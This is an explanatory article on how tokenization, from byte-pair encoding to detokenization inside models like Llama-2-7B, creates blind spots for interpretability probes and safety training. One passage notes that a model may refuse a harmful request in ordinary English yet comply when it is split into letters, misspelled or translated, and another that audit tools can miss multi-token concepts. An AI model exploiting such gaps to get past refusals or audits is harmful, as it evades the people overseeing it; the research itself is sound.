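# How tokenization creates blind spots in language model interpretability and safety training

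## How text is cut into tokens, and how researchers look inside a model

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It works with numbers rather than letters, so a program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, single characters or bytes) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. This step is called tokenization. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model and normally leave it unchanged afterwards.

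Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a language model represent and how they lead to its output. Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, however users phrase them. Both kinds of work deal with meaning, but the model receives tokens, and many different token sequences can express the same meaning. As a result, a researcher may look for a concept in the wrong place, and a model may refuse a harmful request in one wording but comply with it in another.

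### Byte-pair encoding on a four-word corpus

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the most widely used way of building a vocabulary from parts of words, according to *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of measures for comparing tokenizers. It began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, because the translation systems of the time had vocabularies of only 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words badly. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often.

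Sennrich and colleagues illustrated this with a corpus of four words: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. (Their version also adds an end-of-word marker to each word, omitted here to simplify the arithmetic.) Each word starts as a sequence of letters, and the initial vocabulary is the ten letters that occur. The algorithm counts each pair of neighbouring letters. The pair e+s occurs in *newest* and *widest*, so it has a count of 6 + 3 = 9. The pair s+t also has 9, w+e has 8, and l+o and o+w have 7 each. If ties go to the pair that occurs first, the algorithm merges e+s into the token *es*, then counts the pairs again.

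| Merge | Winning pair | Count | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 (tied with s + t) | es | l o w / l o w e r / n e w es t / w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | l o w / l o w e r / n e w est / w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 (tied with o + w) | lo | lo w / lo w e r / n e w est / w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low / low e r / n e w est / w i d est |

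Each merge changes the counts for the next one. The pair w+e occurs 8 times at first but only 2 times after the first merge, because the second *e* of *newest* is now part of the token *es*. The developer chooses only the number of merges. After four merges, the vocabulary has 14 entries, and the corpus has shrunk from 79 letters to 47 tokens, or about 2.9 tokens per word. This ratio is called fragmentation, or fertility in some papers.

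To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word *lowest* does not occur in the corpus. The first two merges turn its last three letters into *est*, the next two turn its first three into *low*, and the result is [low, est]. This split happens to fall between the stem and the ending, but the algorithm is based on counts, not on stems or endings. Even *newest*, the most frequent word in the corpus, is still split into [n, e, w, est].

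The merges also leave unused tokens in the vocabulary. After the fourth merge, *lo* and *es* no longer occur by themselves anywhere in the encoded corpus. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing with *safeguar*, which was always merged into *safeguard* in their training text. These unused tokens are one source of under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that the model rarely or never received in training.

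WordPiece and Unigram are also common. WordPiece merges pieces too, but it picks the merge that most raises the probability of the training text, whereas BPE picks the most frequent pair. Unigram, introduced in *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), instead starts with a large set of candidate pieces and shrinks it. It estimates the probability of each piece and discards those whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the text. The tokenizer then splits each sentence in the most probable way.

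Before any of these algorithms runs, most tokenizers pre-tokenize the text, splitting it at spaces and often at punctuation. No merge can cross these splits. *New York* therefore cannot become a single token, however often it occurs (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026, *TokSuite*). The rules differ between models. GPT-2's tokenizer always splits *we'll* into *we* and *'ll*, while that of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, does not. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the number 1337 into 133 and 7.

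A vocabulary that starts from characters has no entry for a character missing from its training text. Many tokenizers avoid this problem by starting from bytes. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, writes every character as one to four bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. If all 256 are in the vocabulary, the tokenizer can encode any text in any script. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Chinese character three or four, and an emoji four, so a single character can be split into several tokens if the tokenizer has learned few merges for its script.

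### One text, many tokenizations

With the fourteen tokens of the toy vocabulary, the first half of *lowest* can be split as [low], [lo, w] or [l, o, w], and the second half as [est], [es, t] or [e, s, t]. No token spans both halves, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 tokenizations. The tokenizer always returns [low, est], which is the canonical tokenization, and the other eight are non-canonical. All nine decode to the same six letters, so a person reading them on a screen could not tell them apart.

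Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give the exact definition. Let τ be the function that encodes a text as tokens and κ the function that decodes tokens into text. Encoding a text and decoding the result always restores the text, but the reverse can fail. A token sequence δ is canonical exactly when

τ(κ(δ)) = δ,

that is, when it survives a round trip through text. The sequence [lo, w, est] decodes to *lowest*, which encodes to [low, est], so it fails. With real tokenizers the answer can be hard to guess. GPT-2 has tokens for both *Th* and *ing*, yet its canonical tokenization of *Thing* is [T, hing]: BPE replays its merges in order and does not look for the longest match.

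The number of ways to split a text into tokens grows exponentially with its length. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello, world", which GPT-2's vocabulary can split in 78 ways. The model puts nearly all its probability on the canonical tokenization, the one its tokenizer produces. This is expected, since the same tokenizer prepared all the training text, and a non-canonical sequence would not appear there however large the corpus was. But the model's output formula gives every sequence a nonzero probability, so a model can produce sequences that its own tokenizer never would.

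Some models are also trained on non-canonical segmentations. *Between words and characters* (Mielke et al., 2021), a history of tokenization, describes training methods that deliberately sample different segmentations of the same text, including Kudo's subword regularization and BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random. Most current language models were trained with a deterministic tokenizer, so non-canonical segmentations were absent from their training text.

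Non-canonical token sequences can arise without an attack. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and it completed the proverb about the one-eyed man. GPT-2 stores a space together with the word that follows it, and it gave *one* with a leading space a probability of 0.98. When they added a space after *the*, that space became a separate token. Completing the proverb now required *one* without a leading space, which made the sequence non-canonical. The probability fell to 0.0000005, and GPT-2 wrote about the "ills of the world" instead. Developers can cause the same problem on a larger scale. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) cites recent work that removes or reassigns entries in an existing model's vocabulary, which changes how familiar text is split into tokens.

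### Looking inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents that token. If *dogs* is one token, it has one vector, but if it is split into [dog, s], it has two, which the model has to combine.

From then on, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between positions. In *river bank*, it can move information from *river* to *bank*, which helps determine which kind of bank is meant. Each position can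 draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, and much of interpretability consists of working out what activations contain. One common tool is the probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the example of parts of speech. Researchers record the activations for many words whose part of speech they know, train a simple classifier on them, and test it on words they held back. If the classifier can tell nouns from verbs, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

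Activation patching addresses that second point by changing an activation and watching the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool for people without a background in the field, demonstrates the method in a three-run experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts *Paris*. The researcher saves the activation at *Tower* in layer 20.
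2. The model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts *Rome*.
3. The model processes the Colosseum sentence again, but with the saved activation in place of its own at the end of *Colosseum*, also in layer 20. It now predicts *Paris*.

The copied activation was enough to change the answer, so the model used information about the landmark that the activation carried. As Lincroft and colleagues caution, one patch does not show that the information exists only there, or that the same place matters in other sentences. To test both, researchers repeat the experiment across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

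Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a model to continue text, so at this stage it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and to refuse some requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses, and often continues with training on pairs of better and worse responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?* that in supervised fine-tuning developers conventionally compute the training signal from the response alone, so the model learns to answer requests but gets no direct practice in writing them. The requests pass through the same tokenizer as other text, so the model ordinarily learns when to refuse from canonical tokens.

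### Two kinds of blind spot

In the first kind of blind spot, the researcher inspects the wrong position or the wrong unit. The Colosseum experiment depends on which token the researcher patches, a choice that is easy to overlook. *Colosseum* takes four tokens in Llama's vocabulary, and Lincroft and colleagues patched the last one, *um*. Information only flows forward, so the residual stream at the first token cannot distinguish the Colosseum from anything else that begins with that token. A patch or probe there could find nothing, which would be very little evidence about whether the model represents the building. Researchers have to find out by experiment where and how the model combines the tokens into something like a word, a process called detokenization.

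Examining activations one token position at a time can miss information that is spread across many positions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an example in Qwen3-235B, a large open model, although the tokens involved are filler and not pieces of words. The model worked on a counting task with 100 filler tokens in its context, and its score depended on whether the filler was animals or Fibonacci numbers. Copying activations from the animal run into the Fibonacci run at one position made no meaningful difference, but copying the whole span in layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90 percent of the gap in score. Probes also failed at single positions and worked only on an average over the whole span.

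A researcher can end up studying token positions that did not exist when the model wrote the text. Suppose a model writes the number 521 as three separate digit tokens, although its vocabulary also has a token for 521, and a developer saves the reply as plain text. When a researcher re-encodes that text, the tokenizer returns the single canonical token. The researcher then cannot study any computation the model carried out between the digits, because the re-encoded text has one position where the model had three. Units that researchers learn from data raise a related difficulty. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations down into a few directions from a large learned set, and a direction that is active on one spelling of a concept may be inactive on another.

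The second kind of blind spot is a failure of trained behaviour to carry over when the same meaning is expressed in different tokens. A model may refuse a request in ordinary English but comply when the same request is split into single letters, spelled differently or translated into Zulu. This counts as a blind spot only if the model can still understand the request. Otherwise, its answer would be useless and the missing refusal would hardly matter.

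### Tokenization or training data?

BPE gives single tokens to frequent strings and splits the rest into pieces. A rare word, or text in a language with little presence on the internet, therefore tends to break into more tokens, and the model has also had fewer examples to learn from. Either could explain a poor result, so blaming the tokenizer is often premature. There is evidence that both matter. According to Meister's summary of earlier work, Lesci and colleagues (2025) estimated that giving a string one token instead of two can raise the probability a model assigns to it by a factor of up to 17. Rust and colleagues (2021) replaced a multilingual tokenizer with one made for a single language. Performance improved on nearly all tasks, by an amount comparable to the effect of the language's share of the training data.

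Two questions help to sort the evidence. What did the experimenters hold fixed? And could training data explain the result equally well?

Altıntaş and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 differ in architecture, training data and length of training as well as in their tokenizers, so researchers cannot attribute a difference in their behaviour to the tokenizer. They therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data mixture and number of training tokens and with matching initial values, and varied only the tokenizer. Some of the models still learned from far more text than others, because a hundred billion tokens come to about 100 gigabytes of text if each token is one byte, and to about 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2. Training on equal amounts of text would have meant unequal numbers of training steps, which Altıntaş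 and colleagues considered worse, but they did train four models that way as a check.

Testing one model on the same text split into tokens in two ways requires fewer resources and is in some respects better controlled. The wording, meaning and model stay the same, so a shortage of training text on the subject cannot explain a difference in the model's responses. The difference could still arise because the model has had no practice with the non-canonical split, and the experiment alone does not reveal whether the pieces obscure the meaning or are merely new. Training a model on varied segmentations and testing it again would help to separate these explanations.

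Misspelling a request changes both its text and its tokens. Translating it also changes how much training data the model has seen in the request's language, so translation is the hardest case to interpret. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that tolerance for unusual token splits varies strikingly across languages and depends partly on how heavily the tokenizer fragments each language. Heavily fragmented languages often have little training text, so a comparison across languages can't separate the effects of fragmentation and scarce data unless the experimenters also control for the amount of text.

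## How a model rebuilds a word from its pieces

The tokenizer for Meta's Llama-2-7B splits the word *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. None of these tokens means "north" or "east". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* to introduce the puzzle of detokenization. The position and layer where the model assembles the word determine where a probe or patch might find it.

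### The last piece

Information in the model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a word's last token is the first position where the model can combine all the pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does so in *From Tokens to Words*. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made an equal number of nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as *ing* at the end. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords based on Llama-2-7B's activations. At the last token, its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89 percent in layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61 percent. Tokens that often occur together would have helped the classifier at both positions, so the difference suggests that the last token's activation reflects the completed word.

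Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the word could be identified from the model's activations. They split single-token words into two to five random pieces, put ordinary text in front, and compared the activation at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80 percent of the time. The original word was the closest match in at least one layer for 93.2 percent of these words, and for 66 percent of words broken up by a typo.

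Words that naturally take several tokens have no single embedding to compare with, so the researchers copied the activation of each word's last token into a new prompt, where it stood in for a word the model was asked to repeat. In 77.4 percent of cases, the model wrote the right word when given the activation from at least one layer. It may have represented some of the other words in a form that this prompt could not reveal.

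As a model forms a representation of a whole word, it loses information about the word's individual tokens. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the activation at one position, the token at that position and its neighbors. At the last token of names such as *Star Wars*, the probes' accuracy drops sharply in the early layers, both for the current token and for the ones before it, but other tokens show no such drop. The researchers found the same token erasure at the ends of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, and they interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a unit of meaning.

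They also turned erasure into a score for finding such units. For each stretch of text, the score adds up how far the probability of the correct tokens falls between layer 1 and layer 9, then subtracts any fall for tokens outside the stretch. In an article on the pianist Thelonious Monk, *dramatic* and *twists* scored highest. The score is a weak detector, so erasure is better as evidence that something happens at the last piece than as a tool for listing the words a model knows. On Wikipedia text, 44.9 percent of the sequences it picked for Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names, but it found less than 2 percent of all the multi-token words there. For Llama-3-8B, only 5 percent of its picks were words or names.

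### Canonicity

To find out how the pieces combine, a researcher needs to know what a successful result looks like. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, therefore used only words that have a token of their own, such as *table*, and ran each one through the model twice, once whole and once cut in two, as *ta+ble*. The whole word supplies the target. Their measure of success is canonicity:

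canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

Here h_split is the residual stream at the last piece of the split word, and h_whole is the residual stream at the single token. Both come from layer 30 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, counting from zero. By layer 30 the computation is mostly complete, while the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

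Busigin and Pinter also compared the model's predictions, because similar vectors may not produce similar behaviour. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as after the whole word in 78 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth.

When *advanced* is split into *ad+vanced*, the model predicts nearly the same continuations as it does after the whole word, including *technology*. When it is split into *advance+d*, the model predicts *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. The same happens with *shown*. The split *sh+own* has a canonicity of 0.96, but *show+n* has 0.29 and leads the model to predict *ights*, as if the *n* were the start of *nights*. Surprisingly, the two splits that fail are the ones a grammarian would make, between a stem and its ending.

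The tokenizer encodes *advanced* as a single token, so the model had few chances in training to learn that a separate *d* can complete the word. This may play a part, as with any non-canonical split.

### Attention first, then the MLP

Besides attention, each transformer layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Busigin and Pinter separated the contributions of attention and the MLP by using pairs of split words that share one piece. In each pair, the model rebuilds one word well and the other badly.

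*Po+or* and *err+or* share their last piece, but the model rebuilds *poor* (canonicity 0.91) and largely fails with *error* (0.48). Both runs start with the same vector at *or*, so the difference must come from the first piece, which can affect the last only through attention. *Fo+lder* (0.94) and *fo+od* (0.51) share their first piece, so attention has almost the same information to pass on in both runs, and the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece. Busigin and Pinter collected more than 6,000 pairs of each type.

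They then applied activation patching. In the *err+or* run, they replaced the output of layer 1 attention at *or* with the output from the *po+or* run and let the model finish. If this output carries what distinguishes the two words, the late activation should move towards *poor*, a word that is not in the input. They measured the share of the gap that a patch closes:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

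All three terms are similarities to the word from the successful run. Across the pairs with a shared last piece, the patch raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful splits. It closed 0.25 / 0.47, or 53 percent, of the gap, more than a patch to any other single component in any layer. The patch also made the most likely next token match the most likely token after the whole source word more often, in 27.6 percent of cases instead of 3.5 percent. A patch from an unrelated word raised this only to 3.9 percent.

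Attention constantly carries information between neighbouring words, so the effect might have been unrelated to assembling words. To check, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to pairs such as *the cat* and *a cat*. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8 percent for split words.

For pairs with the same first piece, such as *folder* and *food*, the attention patch closed 1 percent of the gap, while patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53 percent. The two figures of 53 percent come from different sets of pairs, so they cannot be added together to explain the whole process. Together, the results suggest that attention brings a signal from the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last one.

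Attention consists of many heads that work in parallel, and three of them accounted for 39 of the 53 percentage points. Replacing the outputs of these three heads can change which word the model builds. Yet the outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, so a researcher who searched them for that word would find almost nothing.

### Longer words and other models

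Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with words cut into as many as six pieces, again using only words that also have a single token. One pair, *ant+ic+ipa+tion* and *part+ic+ipa+tion*, differs only in the first piece. They patched the entire residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and noted the first layer at which this closed 80 percent of the gap. This was layer 2 for words in two pieces and layer 6 for words in six. A third piece added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one.

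Middle pieces relay information to the last piece, which helps explain why longer words need so little extra depth. When the researchers overwrote all the middle pieces' activations with those from a failed run, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. In longer words, overwriting the middle pieces together reduced canonicity by more than the sum of their separate effects, so the pieces partly compensate for one another.

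The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but some models needed many more layers than others. The number of layers varied with positional encoding, which is how a model represents token order. Models with learned absolute positions add a separate learned vector for each position in the text. Rotary encoding (RoPE) instead makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, used in BLOOM, also uses distance, lowering attention to tokens that are further away. This table gives the first layer at which the patch closed 80 percent of the gap in seven of the models.

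| Model | Positional encoding | Layers in the model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

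GPT-J and GPT-Neo are the most useful comparison. GPT-J finishes two-piece words at layer 1, and GPT-Neo at layer 5. The training text and tokenizer can't easily explain this difference, because both models learned from the Pile and use GPT-2's tokenizer. Size is also an unlikely explanation, since the much smaller Pythia-410M, which uses RoPE, needs only three layers. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but did not test, that a head with access to distances between tokens can pick out the preceding token in one step, whereas a model with absolute positions first has to work out which token is adjacent.

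Even models with absolute position embeddings start gathering nearby tokens early. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examined the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, without running any text through the model, and found that they favour tokens that are close together and tokens that belong together. GPT-2 evidently starts in its first layer but takes longer to finish, so a layer that suits a probe in Llama may be too early in GPT-2 or OPT.

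### Does the model look words up or compose them?

The meaning of *patrolling* does not follow from the meanings of *pat* and *rolling*, so Feucht and colleagues argue that a model must store its multi-token words in an implicit vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues propose that the MLPs contain an "inner lexicon", from which they retrieve a word after attention has collected its pieces.

Their main evidence comes from removing parts of the computation. They split words such as *eating* into *eat+ing* and, at the last piece, removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. This affected only about 5 percent of the layers, but they could then recover the word 18 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. They also tested whether the model needed the whole word by splitting the names of countries and asking for their capitals.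 Accuracy was 88 percent before any removal, 74 percent after random removals, and 41 percent after they removed the outputs that resembled the country's name.

Busigin and Pinter dispute the idea that the model retrieves a stored entry for the word. They multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Average canonicity rose from 0.78 at factor 0 to 0.95 at the normal setting of 1, then declined. Since there was no threshold or jump, they concluded that the MLP composes the word continuously.

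The experiment is too weak to establish this conclusion. Even if the MLP fetched a stored vector, adding half of that vector to the residual stream and then all of it could produce a smooth rise. A stronger test would vary the MLP's input gradually and check whether its output jumps from one word to another. Kaplan and colleagues also describe a "soft" lexicon, which combines several vectors and may hold a word in more than one layer, so the "lookup" and "composition" accounts are closer than their names suggest.

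The accounts also measure different things, which is why one places the process in layer 1 and the other finds the word most clearly in layer 15. The patching experiments show when the last piece contains enough information for the remaining layers to produce the right late activation. Kaplan and colleagues measured when the activation resembles the word's input embedding, which can happen much later.

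Models may also differ in how much they store whole words and how much they compose them from pieces. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) split 3,432 words in two, ran each piece separately through six models, and added the two vectors. They then fitted a linear transformation on some of the words to turn these sums into the vectors of the whole words. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the transformation identified words it had not been fitted on with high precision through most of the network. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5, it worked in early layers and then deteriorated. In two Llama models, it worked only moderately at the embedding layer and failed almost immediately afterwards.

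When Peng and colleagues gave the Llama models both pieces in the same input, the sums matched the whole words well in the middle layers. Llama seems to build the word only when the pieces appear together, which the researchers see as a possible sign of memorization. Their six models did not include Llama-2-7B, the main subject of the other studies. A method that relies on simple addition and works in Gemma could easily fail on a Llama model.

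### Recovering words from single characters

Cutting every word into single characters is the hardest version of the task, because the tokens no longer show where the larger pieces begin and end. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice science and common-sense questions split this way. At each layer and position, they listed the five vocabulary entries closest to the activation. Their recovery score is the share of the question's original tokens that appear anywhere in these lists.

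| Model | Best recovery score on ARC-Easy (%) | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Change with single characters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 96.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 95.6 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9 | 88.6 | −35.8 |

Across the four sets of questions, the best scores ranged from 51.1 to 96.8 percent. The models rebuild words from letters, but the number of words they recover does not reliably predict how well they answer. Qwen recovered a smaller share than Llama but lost far less accuracy. When the models recover words seems to matter more. Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, whereas Llama recovers about a quarter early and the rest much later. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words' directions from the residual stream, starting in the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply in all three models. Removing them only from later layers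 made little difference, even in Llama, which recovers most of its words late.

Models again gather the letters through attention within the word. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention between letters of the same original token in the first five layers, recovery fell in every model. Longer tokens were also harder to recover, especially for Qwen, whose score dropped from 0.86 for tokens of two characters to 0.39 for tokens of five or more. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models lost fewer points on the same questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version lost 24.5 points, the 3-billion version 6.7, and the 7-billion version 2.3. These models come from the same developer and share similar training, so a given tokenizer does not set a fixed limit on what a model can rebuild.

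### Predicting a failed reconstruction

If the outcome depends on the early layers, it should be possible to spot a failure there. Busigin and Pinter ranked split words by canonicity and took the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures. Their probe is the direction that runs from the average failed activation to the average successful one:

d = (μ_successful − μ_failed) / ‖μ_successful − μ_failed‖

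The further an activation lies along d, the more likely the split is to succeed. The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the probe scored 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words inside Wikipedia sentences. A direction learned from isolated words still scored 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across all twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

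Leaving out the middle 60 percent makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where many splits are neither clear successes nor clear failures. The probe also predicts canonicity, which tracks the model's behaviour only imperfectly. Even in the top fifth, the most likely next token after the split word differs from the one after the whole word in 22 percent of cases. The probe could still flag suspicious words with little compute, before the model produces any output.

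### Where to read a concept that spans several tokens

To test whether a model represents the word *northeastern*, it is better to start by probing the last piece, since a probe on the first piece cannot settle the question, as with *Colosseum*. The model's later computations also use the last piece. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attention heads that models use to copy text from earlier in a prompt. Token heads attend to the next piece to be copied, while concept heads attend to the end of the next word, such as *ane* in *window+p+ane*. Disabling the concept heads in Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling the token heads ruined its copying of nonsense but left translation intact.

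Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces can blur the concept. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a plain average of token vectors is the same for *black hole* and *hole black*. They split 500 single-token words in two, such as *air+port*, and tried to identify each word among the 500 from directions associated with its pieces. The first piece alone gave the right word in 29.0 to 58.2 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the average of both pieces did so in 23.4 to 66.8 percent. The researchers then had the model process both pieces followed by an unrelated sentence, and built a direction from its activations on that sentence. This identified the word in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases. The results show how little the separate pieces reveal, but they do not measure how well an averaged probe would perform, because the comparison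 used fixed directions for the pieces rather than activations at each position.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, averaged activations for names from news articles. They trained a small vector that prompts Microsoft's Phi-2 model to write out a name from one activation. The last token alone yielded the exact name in about 64 percent of cases at best, and averaging over the name's tokens improved on this. But averaging made the results worse when they tried to get from a landmark to its country. This fits with token erasure, in which the last token loses some of the spelling while it holds more of what the model associates with the name.

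Averaging over tokens does not do similar harm when the property belongs to the whole text, as sentiment does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probes on the last token of a text with probes on the average over all its tokens. For sentiment, the average was better by 0.006 to 0.015 AUROC, which was not statistically significant. Taking the highest score at any token was worse in every case. Averaging is more harmful for a concept that occupies one word in a long text, because the word contributes only a few of the positions in the average.

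Some inspection tools can also miss concepts that span several tokens. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce later. Its developers have used it in safety audits to look for thoughts that a model does not express. Its basic version covers only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, a limit the developers acknowledge and offer extensions to address. Gong and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B needed the idea of a black hole to answer a question, the lens ranked *black* eighth. An auditor could easily overlook that word or take it for the colour.

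The advice to read the last piece is least certain for rare words, technical terms and most proper names, which need it most often. These words have no single token, and Busigin and Pinter could test only words that do, because canonicity requires a whole-word activation as its target. Nobody has yet shown that the same two stages assemble words without one. Morand and colleagues found that whether the model could write out a name from its last token depended more on the name's frequency in a large training corpus than on its number of tokens. For an obscure chemical or a little-known person, a probe's failure at the last piece may therefore reflect a gap in the training data, a concept that the model spreads over several positions, or both.

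## When token boundaries cut across roots, endings and sounds

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries a meaning or a grammatical function. *Books* has two, the stem *book* and the plural ending *s*. Splitting the word into [book, s] is morphologically aligned because the boundary falls between the morphemes, while [boo, ks] is misaligned because it cuts through the stem. Much research on tokenizers assumes that aligned tokens are easier for a model to process.

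Llama-2-7B's failure with *advance+d* is a counterexample, but *advanced* is a common word with its own token. Aligning token boundaries with roots and endings should matter more for rare words, because the model can only process them through their parts.

### Rare words in BERT

BERT, a model Google released in 2018, splits *superbizarre* into *superb*, *iza* and *rre*, so an insult begins with a word of praise. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, tested whether better splits would help. They searched Amazon reviews, scientific papers and Reddit posts for English words made of a stem with prefixes or suffixes. They labelled each word according to the texts where it mostly occurred. For example, *applausive* counted as positive because it appeared mainly in favourable reviews.

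They then trained BERT to predict the label from the word alone, using either BERT's normal tokens or tokens that follow the morphemes. Both versions used the same vocabulary. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of a method's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

| Source of the words | Labels | Normal tokens | Morpheme tokens | Stem only |
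|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | positive or negative | 62.4 | 63.9 | 57.3 |
| Scientific papers | physics or computer science | 70.0 | 72.3 | 69.7 |
| Reddit posts | entertainment or discussion | 66.4 | 70.1 | 68.4 |

People scored only 71 to 78 percent on samples of these words, so gains of 1.5 to 3.7 points are worth having. On the Reddit words, a version of BERT that received only the stem beat BERT with its normal tokens, so breaking up the stem hurt accuracy more than leaving out the prefixes and suffixes.

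The benefit appeared only for words that occurred at most 500 times. For more frequent words, BERT's normal tokens did about as well or better. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this difference to memorization. BERT splits *mobilize* into *mob+ili+ze*, but the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, BERT's main training text, so the model can memorize what the sequence means. *Templatize* never occurs there, so BERT has to compute its meaning from *te+mp+lat+ize*.

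Words with prefixes gained almost twice as much as words with suffixes. BERT's tokenizer broke up the stem in about 90 percent of cases with a prefix and about half of those with a suffix. It split *overseasoned* into *overseas+oned*, and the model gave the correct label, negative, an average probability of 0.22. With *over* and *seasoned* as separate tokens, the probability was 0.96.

Besides moving the cuts, the morpheme version put a hyphen after each prefix and restored letters that a suffix had displaced, as in *isotope+ize* for *isotopize*. Some of the gain may come from these two other changes.

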